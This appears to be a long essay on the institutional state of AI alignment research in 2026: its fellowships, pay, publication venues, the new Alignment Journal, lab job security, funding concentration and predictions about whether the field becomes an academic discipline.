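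Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to work on a project with an experienced mentor for a few months. The best known is MATS, based in Berkeley and London. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the 12-week program gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. MATS trained 446 fellows in its first four years, with more than 100 mentors from the frontier labs, nonprofits and the UK's AI Security Institute.

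About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers. MATS has described how it chose them. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then graded the rest. For the track that runs experiments on AI models, the score was:

$$S = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,Q$$

*R* is research skill, *Q* is soft skills and *T* is technical skill, half of which is machine-learning engineering. The multiplier *m* is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant.

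Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical cognitive scientist, scores 80 out of 100 for research, 60 for technical skill and 80 for soft skills. With directly relevant experience she would get 40 + 21 + 12 = 73. If the grader thinks her experiments on children are distant from the project, her research points fall from 40 to 24 and her total to 57. The top 600 or so applicants went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. Discounting less relevant research makes sense for a 12-week project, which leaves little time to learn a new subject, but it disadvantages people from distant disciplines, as hiring committees already do.

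The Anthropic Fellows programme lasts four months. *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago notice for its graduate students, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows need no previous experience, and in one early cohort over 80% produced papers. More than 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full time.

Anthropic also recruits people who have already made a career elsewhere. In late 2026 it opened applications for a residency of six weeks to six months, open to professors, founders of technology companies and senior engineers with no background in machine learning required (Anthropic, 2026). A separate fellowship, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy specialists. Ruth's PhD would make her eligible. But fellows mostly test and improve how well Claude, Anthropic's AI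 model, reasons about their own subjects, so only part of the work is alignment research.

Smaller programmes have multiplied too. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers funded schemes that accept people from outside the usual academic and company routes, and most of them don't require a PhD or machine learning publications. BlueDot Impact gives small grants quickly for individual projects.

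### Where the fellows go

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. A survey it ran in 2025 can't confirm the first figure, because only 123 people replied, probably the more successful ones, and the survey's table and written summary disagree about how many work in safety organisations. The alumni might also have entered the field even without the programme. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, asked what difference the programme had made. Of the respondents, 10% said it had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

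Other fellowships probably place a smaller share of their graduates, because so many people finish them. One forecast from spring 2026 was for 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships that year. If the 620 technical staff on the 2025 list grew by 21% in a year, there would be about 130 new jobs. If people left as fast as the most interdisciplinary biomedical researchers do, replacing them would add about 54 openings. That makes fewer than 200 openings, with at least ten fellows for each.

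The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the list misses many jobs and some fellowships are short, remote or for people who already have a post. But if 80% of these fellows stayed, they would outnumber the existing workforce by more than two to one. Either the headcount is far too low or most programmes retain a much smaller share of their fellows than MATS does.

Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find people. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow several times larger but was held back by a shortage of talent, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (*年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year.

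Interviews that MATS held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders help to explain this. The field is short of senior researchers who can choose good problems and supervise others. Each can train only a few juniors, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. AI agents have made this worse, because they now do much of the routine coding that beginners used to learn on, and experienced engineers are better at spotting when the agents do it badly.

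As a result, applicants face a long search. Pranjal Garg spent months applying for research posts in AI safety, mostly without success, and read so many project descriptions that he decided to analyse them. His *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) collects projects from MATS and three other programmes and treats each as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should learn.

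### Pay and permanent posts

The table gives pay as a yearly rate, although the first four posts are temporary.

| Post | Pay at a yearly rate | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow, 12 weeks | $65,000, plus housing and meals | $12,000 in total |
| Anthropic Fellow, four months | $200,000 | About $15,000 a month |
| Anthropic conceptual reasoning fellow, four months | $300,000–500,000 | Access to its frontier models |
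| Anthropic resident, up to six months | $350,000–500,000 | Own budget and frontier models |
| METR staff | Up to $503,000 | Not stated |

A well-funded nonprofit can therefore match a frontier lab's pay, at least for residents. Universities are in a weaker position. Schmidt Sciences' academic grants in 2025 averaged $370,000 per project, less than one year of METR's top salary. Giving a PhD student as much computing as an Anthropic Fellow gets would cost $180,000 a year, about half the average grant.

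Universities can offer permanent posts. There seems to be no count of faculty posts or PhD programmes in alignment, so the best clue is which departments employ the field's professors. Among the eight senior editors of the Alignment Journal, founded in 2026, Dylan Hadfield-Menell is in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, Andrew Saxe is in theoretical neuroscience at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy is in electrical engineering and management science at Stanford. Another, Daniel Murfet, gave up a permanent post in mathematics at Melbourne to lead research at Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn. All four university posts are in older disciplines rather than in alignment.

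### How much machine-learning research concerns safety

Publications have increased much faster than headcounts. In 2026, researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had accepted since 2019. The model read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

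| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while the listed technical staff only doubled. Either people on the list were each publishing far more or, more plausibly, most of the new papers came from people not on it.

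The affiliations support the second explanation. The researchers searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgments for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then had a model check each match. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of 954 (about 16%) in 2026. The dedicated organisations publish more every year, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change this result.

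Among papers with a connection, MATS led the most (48), followed by Mila, a Quebec research institute (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Papers were credited more generously to Mila than to companies. If any affiliation counts, however minor, Google DeepMind comes first with 107 papers, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in only 10.

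Whether all of this is alignment research depends on how broadly one defines the term. The largest subject is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment with 457. Attacks on models, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make models misbehave) and safeguards together account for another 783, a third of the total. Companies would want much of that work done even if nobody worried about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. AI control, Redwood Research's subject, has nine papers.

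Authors may also have started calling familiar work safety research now that there is money for it, as some researchers did with "complexity" in Europe. The safety organisations publish much of their work in reports and blog posts, which the study didn't cover, so their shrinking share of conference papers is a poor measure of their share of the field's ideas.

### What each venue counts for

In machine learning, conferences have the prestige that journals have in most disciplines. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR generally accept 20–30% of submissions. Computer science departments count papers there towards hiring and tenure, while philosophy and economics departments look mainly for journal articles. The Alignment Journal's founders complain that conference reviewers are rushed and favour quick gains in performance over understanding, and that work beyond ordinary computer science often doesn't fit.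 The founders have an interest in criticising rival venues, but the physics and software-engineering evidence on unfamiliar topics is consistent with their complaints.

Workshops, which are small meetings often attached to the big conferences, accept more speculative work, but a workshop paper does little for a career because it usually isn't a formal publication. Preprints make results public and citable immediately, but they haven't been peer reviewed.

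The most distinctive venue is the Alignment Forum, a public website where people post and comment on alignment. The founders of an early online hub for the field reasoned that twenty years earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but that the internet let a forum do much more. Posts appear immediately, and a few attract expert criticism within days, but most get little. Tenure committees have no way to weigh any of them.

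Alignment employers care less about where candidates publish. Managers in the 2025 interviews gave the most weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials and publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise nearly all their students highly. Someone can therefore become well known in alignment through fellowships and forum posts but have done almost nothing that would count in university hiring. Moving from a university into alignment is easier, since Anthropic and others now pay professors to make the move.

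Philosophers are getting a venue that their departments will recognise. *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (OSPAIC) will be an annual volume from Oxford University Press, with a first conference in Washington in June 2027 and a $10,000 prize for the best paper. One of its editors, Seth Lazar, is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. The Oxford volume bans papers written by AI, while the journal's founders planned to let authors and reviewers use language models freely.

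### The Alignment Journal

*The Alignment Journal* opened submissions to everyone in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its founders want peer review to be as quick as forum discussion and as careful as review at a good journal. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, and seven advisers can hear complaints against them. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training AI models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. Three advisers and one senior editor work for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One member of the founding team thought the risk of bias from taking the labs' money would outweigh the benefit. Philanthropic funds are paying for the first year.

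Reviewers are paid, which is rare in academic publishing. The founders first sketched a rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 more for each week before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early, would earn 2 × (100 + 400) + 200 = $1,200, and the reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The founders tried a simpler version at a conference in 2025. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies.

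The Alignment Journal lists papers under review on its website so that researchers can volunteer to review them. In late 2026 it listed four papers, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. One proves that a panel of AI reviewers can keep an AI agent safe even if no single reviewer is trustworthy, provided that their interests balance one another in a certain way. Another critically surveys proposed methods for controlling an AI more capable than people.

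The scope is narrow. A paper needs a claim that would still matter without the particular model or benchmark used, such as a theorem, a formal framework or a precise conceptual argument. The editors accept experiments that test such a claim, and they welcome mathematics, game theory, statistical physics, moral philosophy and impossibility proofs. They will reject most new benchmarks, interpretability findings without a formal claim about what they establish, and attack-and-defence papers that don't engage with theory. These are some of the most common kinds of safety paper at machine-learning conferences.

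The journal is also unlikely, for now, to review work on human–AI interaction, cognitive science, the ethics and governance of AI, or practical security. The founders explained early on that they could review a subject well only if they had a good editor for it, and that a new journal in a mathematical field could suffer if it seemed soft. Limiting its scope is a reasonable way for the journal to earn a reputation, but it means Ruth could not send her work to the first journal devoted to alignment.

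A paper in the journal can't appear in another journal or conference, and one that has already appeared at a conference needs substantial new material to qualify. Young authors with a suitable theorem therefore have to choose between a conference that every computer science department knows and a journal that has no record yet. Choosing the journal is less risky for established researchers, so its early success probably depends on how many of them submit.

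### How secure the jobs are

Researchers at frontier labs have high salaries and unmatched access to models, but no tenure. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

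The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine rule and still frighten people who broke none. The case matters beyond OpenAI because evaluators such as METR depend on what lab employees tell them. A professor who criticised her university could lose friends and grants, but tenure would make it hard to dismiss her for it.

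The day before OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio founded Mila and, more recently, a nonprofit that does safety research, so he can also offer people who leave somewhere to work. Anthropic's fellowships and residency instead draw people into a frontier company. If METR's experience is typical, senior researchers who followed Bengio's advice would easily find well-paid work, but they would lose everyday access to the labs' unreleased models.

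## What the earlier fields predict for AI alignment

Alignment now has a journal, training programmes and well-paid jobs, but no departments. Behavioral economics was in a similar position before economics absorbed it, while complexity science became a scientific platform and cybernetics faded. Alignment could follow any of these paths, support a permanent sector of independent institutes, or become a discipline. Different topics within alignment may have different outcomes, so it is more useful to test predictions about particular kinds of work over the next five to ten years.

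### Absorption into machine learning

Machine learning is the discipline most likely to absorb alignment. Computer science departments have permanent posts, already give credit for papers at the three main conferences, and have plenty of students who want to study the subject. "Academia is not hurting for students," the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Safety's share of the papers at those conferences is already rising fast, mostly because of researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations.

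Some people expected academia to play a larger role in AI safety. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that so much ordinary university research overlapped with safety that the field was less neglected than its supporters believed. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* advised grantmakers to work out which topics universities would cover and plan around them.

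Absorption should favour topics that give measurable results on existing models, while conceptual and philosophical work shrinks as a share of the field. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes how this could happen. In its example, Alice spends a few months on a hard theoretical problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob chooses an easier problem and gets results, so his funders keep paying him.

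Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easier ones, and each year funders renew 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. After two renewals, 4 people remain on the hard problems and 36 on the easier ones, although nobody decided that the hard ones mattered less.

A reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible, because people should work where they can make progress. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could be the right ones, but the selection for easy problems would happen whether or not they are.

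Training AI models on human feedback is one technique that industry has kept. Alignment researchers developed it partly as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that companies used it to build better products and that the next step mostly never came. People who rated answers for OpenAI preferred those of a model trained with this method to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. Paul Christiano, who originated the method, thinks it mattered much less to ChatGPT's success than Ngo does. Still, the method spread faster than any answer to the question of how to supervise more capable systems. When financial economists drew on psychology, they similarly kept the anomalies and cared less about why investors behaved as they did.

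*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo as saying that one of the community's mistakes was giving up some clarity about advanced AI to conform to machine learning's way of seeing things. Other researchers may leave conceptual work because they think it is no longer needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The article disagrees with him.

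Absorption would look less likely if conceptual papers kept or increased their share of safety papers at the three conferences by 2031, or if computer science departments regularly refused tenure to people whose best work is on safety. If the number of safety papers fell sharply soon after safety funding did, that would probably mean many authors had called their work safety research only to get funding.

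### Independent institutes

The Santa Fe Institute has lasted four decades as a private institute without departments or degrees, while the New England Complex Systems Institute declined when its gifts stopped. Alignment's nonprofits have one advantage over both, because they employ many people full time and someone can make a career by moving among them. They also have their own ways of passing on ideas without a department, including the careers advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions described in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*.

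But a field held together this way has no clear boundary. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026) that a loose movement led by whoever has the most prestige attracts resources easily and is easy to capture. He estimates that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs. In the public headcount, 85 of 620 technical staff (about 14%) work at the three best-known labs. Either the headcount misses most lab researchers, or Habryka gives each of them, on average, more than six times the weight of someone elsewhere.

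Habryka would feel better about the field if it had formal membership, journals or something like courts. He also thinks the world might be better off without a single field, with existing disciplines studying the problem in their own ways. He expects they would reason less well about it but be harder to hijack.

If several donors keep funding the field, a few large institutes will probably last, mainly those doing work that companies and universities can't easily do, such as testing companies' models and publishing the results. Most small institutes will probably close or merge. This prediction would be wrong if, by 2031, most of the field's ten largest nonprofits had closed, joined a lab or become university centres.

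### A platform or a discipline

Theoretical alignment research already looks like a platform. Economists, mathematicians and neuroscientists take grants from the UK's Alignment Project or edit the Alignment Journal while keeping their posts in their own departments. If alignment remains a platform, most of the professors the project funds will still be in those departments in 2031, and their students will take degrees in economics or mathematics. Alignment would be becoming something other than a platform if those students were getting permanent university posts in alignment, from hiring committees that used criteria set by alignment researchers.

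A platform also needs people from different specialties to meet. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how AI safety and AI ethics research developed separately. Safety researchers began with technology and neglected AI's wider effects on society, though they have since taken up governance and the safety of whole systems. Ethics researchers started from visible harms and have their own conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, cited in the study, found that the groups variously confront each other, ignore each other, keep their work separate or try to connect the two fields. Ruth, the hypothetical cognitive scientist, might find the people most interested in her experiments at the ethics conferences.

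AI safety is not a discipline by Jerry Jacobs's test of departments and degrees, although the philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls it "an academic discipline" in its opening lines. There is an intellectual case for making it one. A commenter on *Alignment versus AI Alignment* argues that the disciplines that study human values are far from the engineering disciplines. But cyberneticians could have said much the same about the study of living things and machines, and American universities did not give them lasting departments.

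Student demand could decide whether alignment becomes a discipline, as it probably did for computer science, because deans fund posts partly according to enrolment. A university may well open an alignment department in the next few years. But a discipline needs many such departments that hire one another's graduates, and none of the earlier fields had them within ten years of its first big grants. If ten universities were paying for permanent posts in alignment departments out of their own budgets by 2036, the earlier fields would have been a poor guide.

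### If the main funder left

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 54% of the philanthropic money that Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. Without it, the total would fall from about $1.85 billion to $852 million, still more than in 2025. The effective number of funders would rise from 3.0 to 5.5, so the field would look less concentrated despite losing more than half its money. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic also gave only half as much as forecast, about $577 million would be left, and some of that is for other causes.

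Nonprofits would suffer most from losing Coefficient's money. Hiring freezes would come at once, and closures would follow as current grants ran out. Redwood Research's grant covers two years and Epoch AI's covers three. Professors would lose research money but keep their salaries. Many of the nonprofits' senior staff would probably go to frontier labs, which could afford to hire them. If the nonprofits replaced most of the lost money within two years, that would show that they depended on Coefficient less than they seem to.

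If a major funder left AI alignment, the field's survival would depend on whether others were ready to take over. Warren Weaver shifted his funding from molecular biology to crops just as biologists were discovering the structure of DNA, according to *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, but governments were already spending more on molecular biology than he was. When the Macy Foundation stopped its conferences on cybernetics, no funder of that size replaced it. If Anthropic's employees and founders give heavily to alignment, Coefficient could leave with other funders in place, as Weaver did, although the new donors' wealth would depend on the industry that the field studies.

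A funder can also change a field by continuing to fund it with different priorities. In alignment, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a model) to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods. Transformer, the publication that reports both complaints, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

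These are critics' views and don't establish that grantmakers caused the boom. A better test would compare what nonprofits and universities work on before and after a funder announces new priorities. If funders steer the field as strongly as the critics think, nonprofits should change topics within a year or two and universities more slowly.

### Can lab jobs replace faculty lines?

Ben-David and Collins thought that a new science needs a new kind of career, and frontier labs provide one for alignment. None of the other hybrid fields covered here had such wealthy employers so early in their development.

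A faculty position usually outlasts the person who holds it. When a professor of labour economics retires, the department can argue for hiring another. A company, by contrast, can drop a subject whenever its plans change, though the researchers who worked on it may keep their jobs. Google DeepMind, for example, announced in late 2025 that it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

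Publication works differently too. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers having room for research with no commercial use, though he thinks that room would be harder to protect now.

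Labs also recruit professors who would otherwise supervise PhD students. If enough professors leave, the labs will have to do more of the slow training that universities now do for them.

Lab jobs can therefore probably stand in for faculty positions on topics that make products better or reassure customers and regulators, but they are a poor substitute on topics where research is likely to turn up reasons not to build the product. A lab that kept a large team on such a topic for ten years and let it publish unwelcome results would be strong evidence against this view.

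### What the earlier fields did not have

The most obvious difference between alignment and the earlier fields is money. The Santa Fe Institute's founders planned to spend $80 million on forty chairs, or $2 million each. Prices have more than tripled since 1984, so a chair like that would now cost over $6 million. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution would pay for about 25 of them. Alignment's funders could therefore fix a shortage of posts like the one that held back biophysics in the 1930s, but their largest grants have gone to independent organisations.

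Funders have reason to be cautious about endowing chairs in AI safety. In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a commenter predicted that a university given such a chair would spend the money on what its professors were already doing and mention AI safety in its press releases. He preferred to fund a particular professor's project. Complexity science partly supports his worry, since European applicants adopted its vocabulary to win grants. But a project grant does not create a post that lasts after the grant ends.

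Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research funding, thinks the new AI donors should copy Weaver. In *turning risk appetite into impact* (2026), he says Weaver put about 80% of his division's budget into molecular biology for roughly twenty years before moving on. Gilliam wants the OpenAI Foundation to give individual officers the same freedom to specialise in a very young field. His evidence comes from one exceptional officer, who had two great successes but whose grants did much less for biophysics.

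Gilliam's history also shows how long such bets take. In 1948, fifteen years into Weaver's programme, the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether molecular biology was too risky to enter. Alignment researchers may not have that long if AI systems powerful enough to transform society arrive in the next few years.

In a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment estimated how long ten fields that aimed to develop a technology took to become self-sustaining. A field was self-sustaining if it could attract money and experts without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18.

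What this implies for alignment depends on when one starts the clock:

| Starting point | Years elapsed by 2026 | Fields self-sustaining by that age | Median reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 26 | 7 of 10 | 2018 |
| 2015, when Open Philanthropy began its AI safety grants | 11 | 1 of 10 | 2033 |

Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field and chose the dates by judgement, and they warn against generalising from their sample. By their definition, alignment is probably not self-sustaining yet, because it relies so heavily on Coefficient. If the later starting date is fairer, alignment would have to develop faster than most of the fields they studied to become self-sustaining before 2030.

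The writer Alexey Guzey is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* that speculative fields normally become established and respected. Eight of the ten fields in the sample succeeded, but this may not support his view because the sample probably has survivorship bias. The two exceptions were research on atom-by-atom manufacturing and on repairing the damage of ageing. One had gone 40 years without becoming self-sustaining, and the other 31.

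AI systems may also do much of the alignment research. Ngo says that Anthropic has pushed hard in the past year to automate this work. He objects that a model that is better at alignment research will also be better at building more capable models. A grant spent on AI agents instead of PhD students also produces results without training future supervisors.

If AI agents do more of the alignment research, topics with results that people can check quickly, such as proofs and experiments on existing models, should grow fastest. Conceptual work should fall further behind, because someone still has to judge whether an argument is any good. This prediction would be less plausible if conceptual papers written mostly by AI passed expert review as often as proofs written mostly by AI.

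### Should alignment seek an academic home?

People who want academic standards think that alignment researchers check one another's work too little. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that machine learning's standards are also too weak for safety research. A capability researcher has to show that a model usually succeeds, while a safety researcher has to show that it won't do something terrible even when someone tries to make it. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time, the remaining 0.1% may be the only cases that matter for safety.

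In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. If 28% of alignment papers had such a check, the chance of finding none in a random sample of ten would be about 4%. The sample is small and Navaie classified the papers alone, but independent checks are evidently uncommon.

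He proposes eight principles that journals, funders and labs could use as standards for scoring papers. These would work as well in a nonprofit as in a university, so the argument for stricter standards is separate from the argument for departments. Tenure, however, makes it safer to tell colleagues they are wrong.

*The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that universities matter because the world relies on them to tell knowledge from quackery, even though they are slow and bureaucratic. Some scholars also worry that the field is too close-knit. They compare research on whether AI systems scheme against their users with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which researchers over-interpreted what they saw because they wanted apes to be capable of language. These scholars still take the risk of scheming seriously.

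Opponents answer that universities are too slow. One commenter thought academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, but that people needed a solution in ten. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Hilton said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years feels that "we can't be standing around writing."

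How far this argument goes depends on how sure one is about the deadline. Suppose $1 million spent on fellowships yields 10 useful papers in the next five years and none afterwards, while the same sum spent on a professorship yields 2 in that time and 40 later. If *p* is the chance that later papers will come too late to matter, the professorship is better when:

$$2 + 40(1 - p) > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.8$$

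The figures are invented, and counting a good fellow's later papers would lower the threshold. But the calculation shows why someone who expects powerful AI soon can still want to fund slow institutions. Coefficient Giving divides its effort similarly. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams allow for a longer wait.

Another objection to a separate home is that it would cut alignment off from the people who build AI. Critics usually point to computer security and warn that if most engineers think safety is another department's responsibility, they will build unsafe systems and leave the specialists to patch them. Wentworth, by contrast, wants more separation. He would recruit physicists into a community mostly apart from the present field, so that they could work on the hardest problems without pressure to produce easy results.

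Behavioral economists ran their own summer camps and also published in mainstream economics journals. Alignment researchers could do the same for experimental work by running their own fellowships and publishing at the main conferences. This is harder for conceptual work. Kahneman and Tversky could put their theory in a form that economists already respected, but much conceptual work on alignment has no such form yet.
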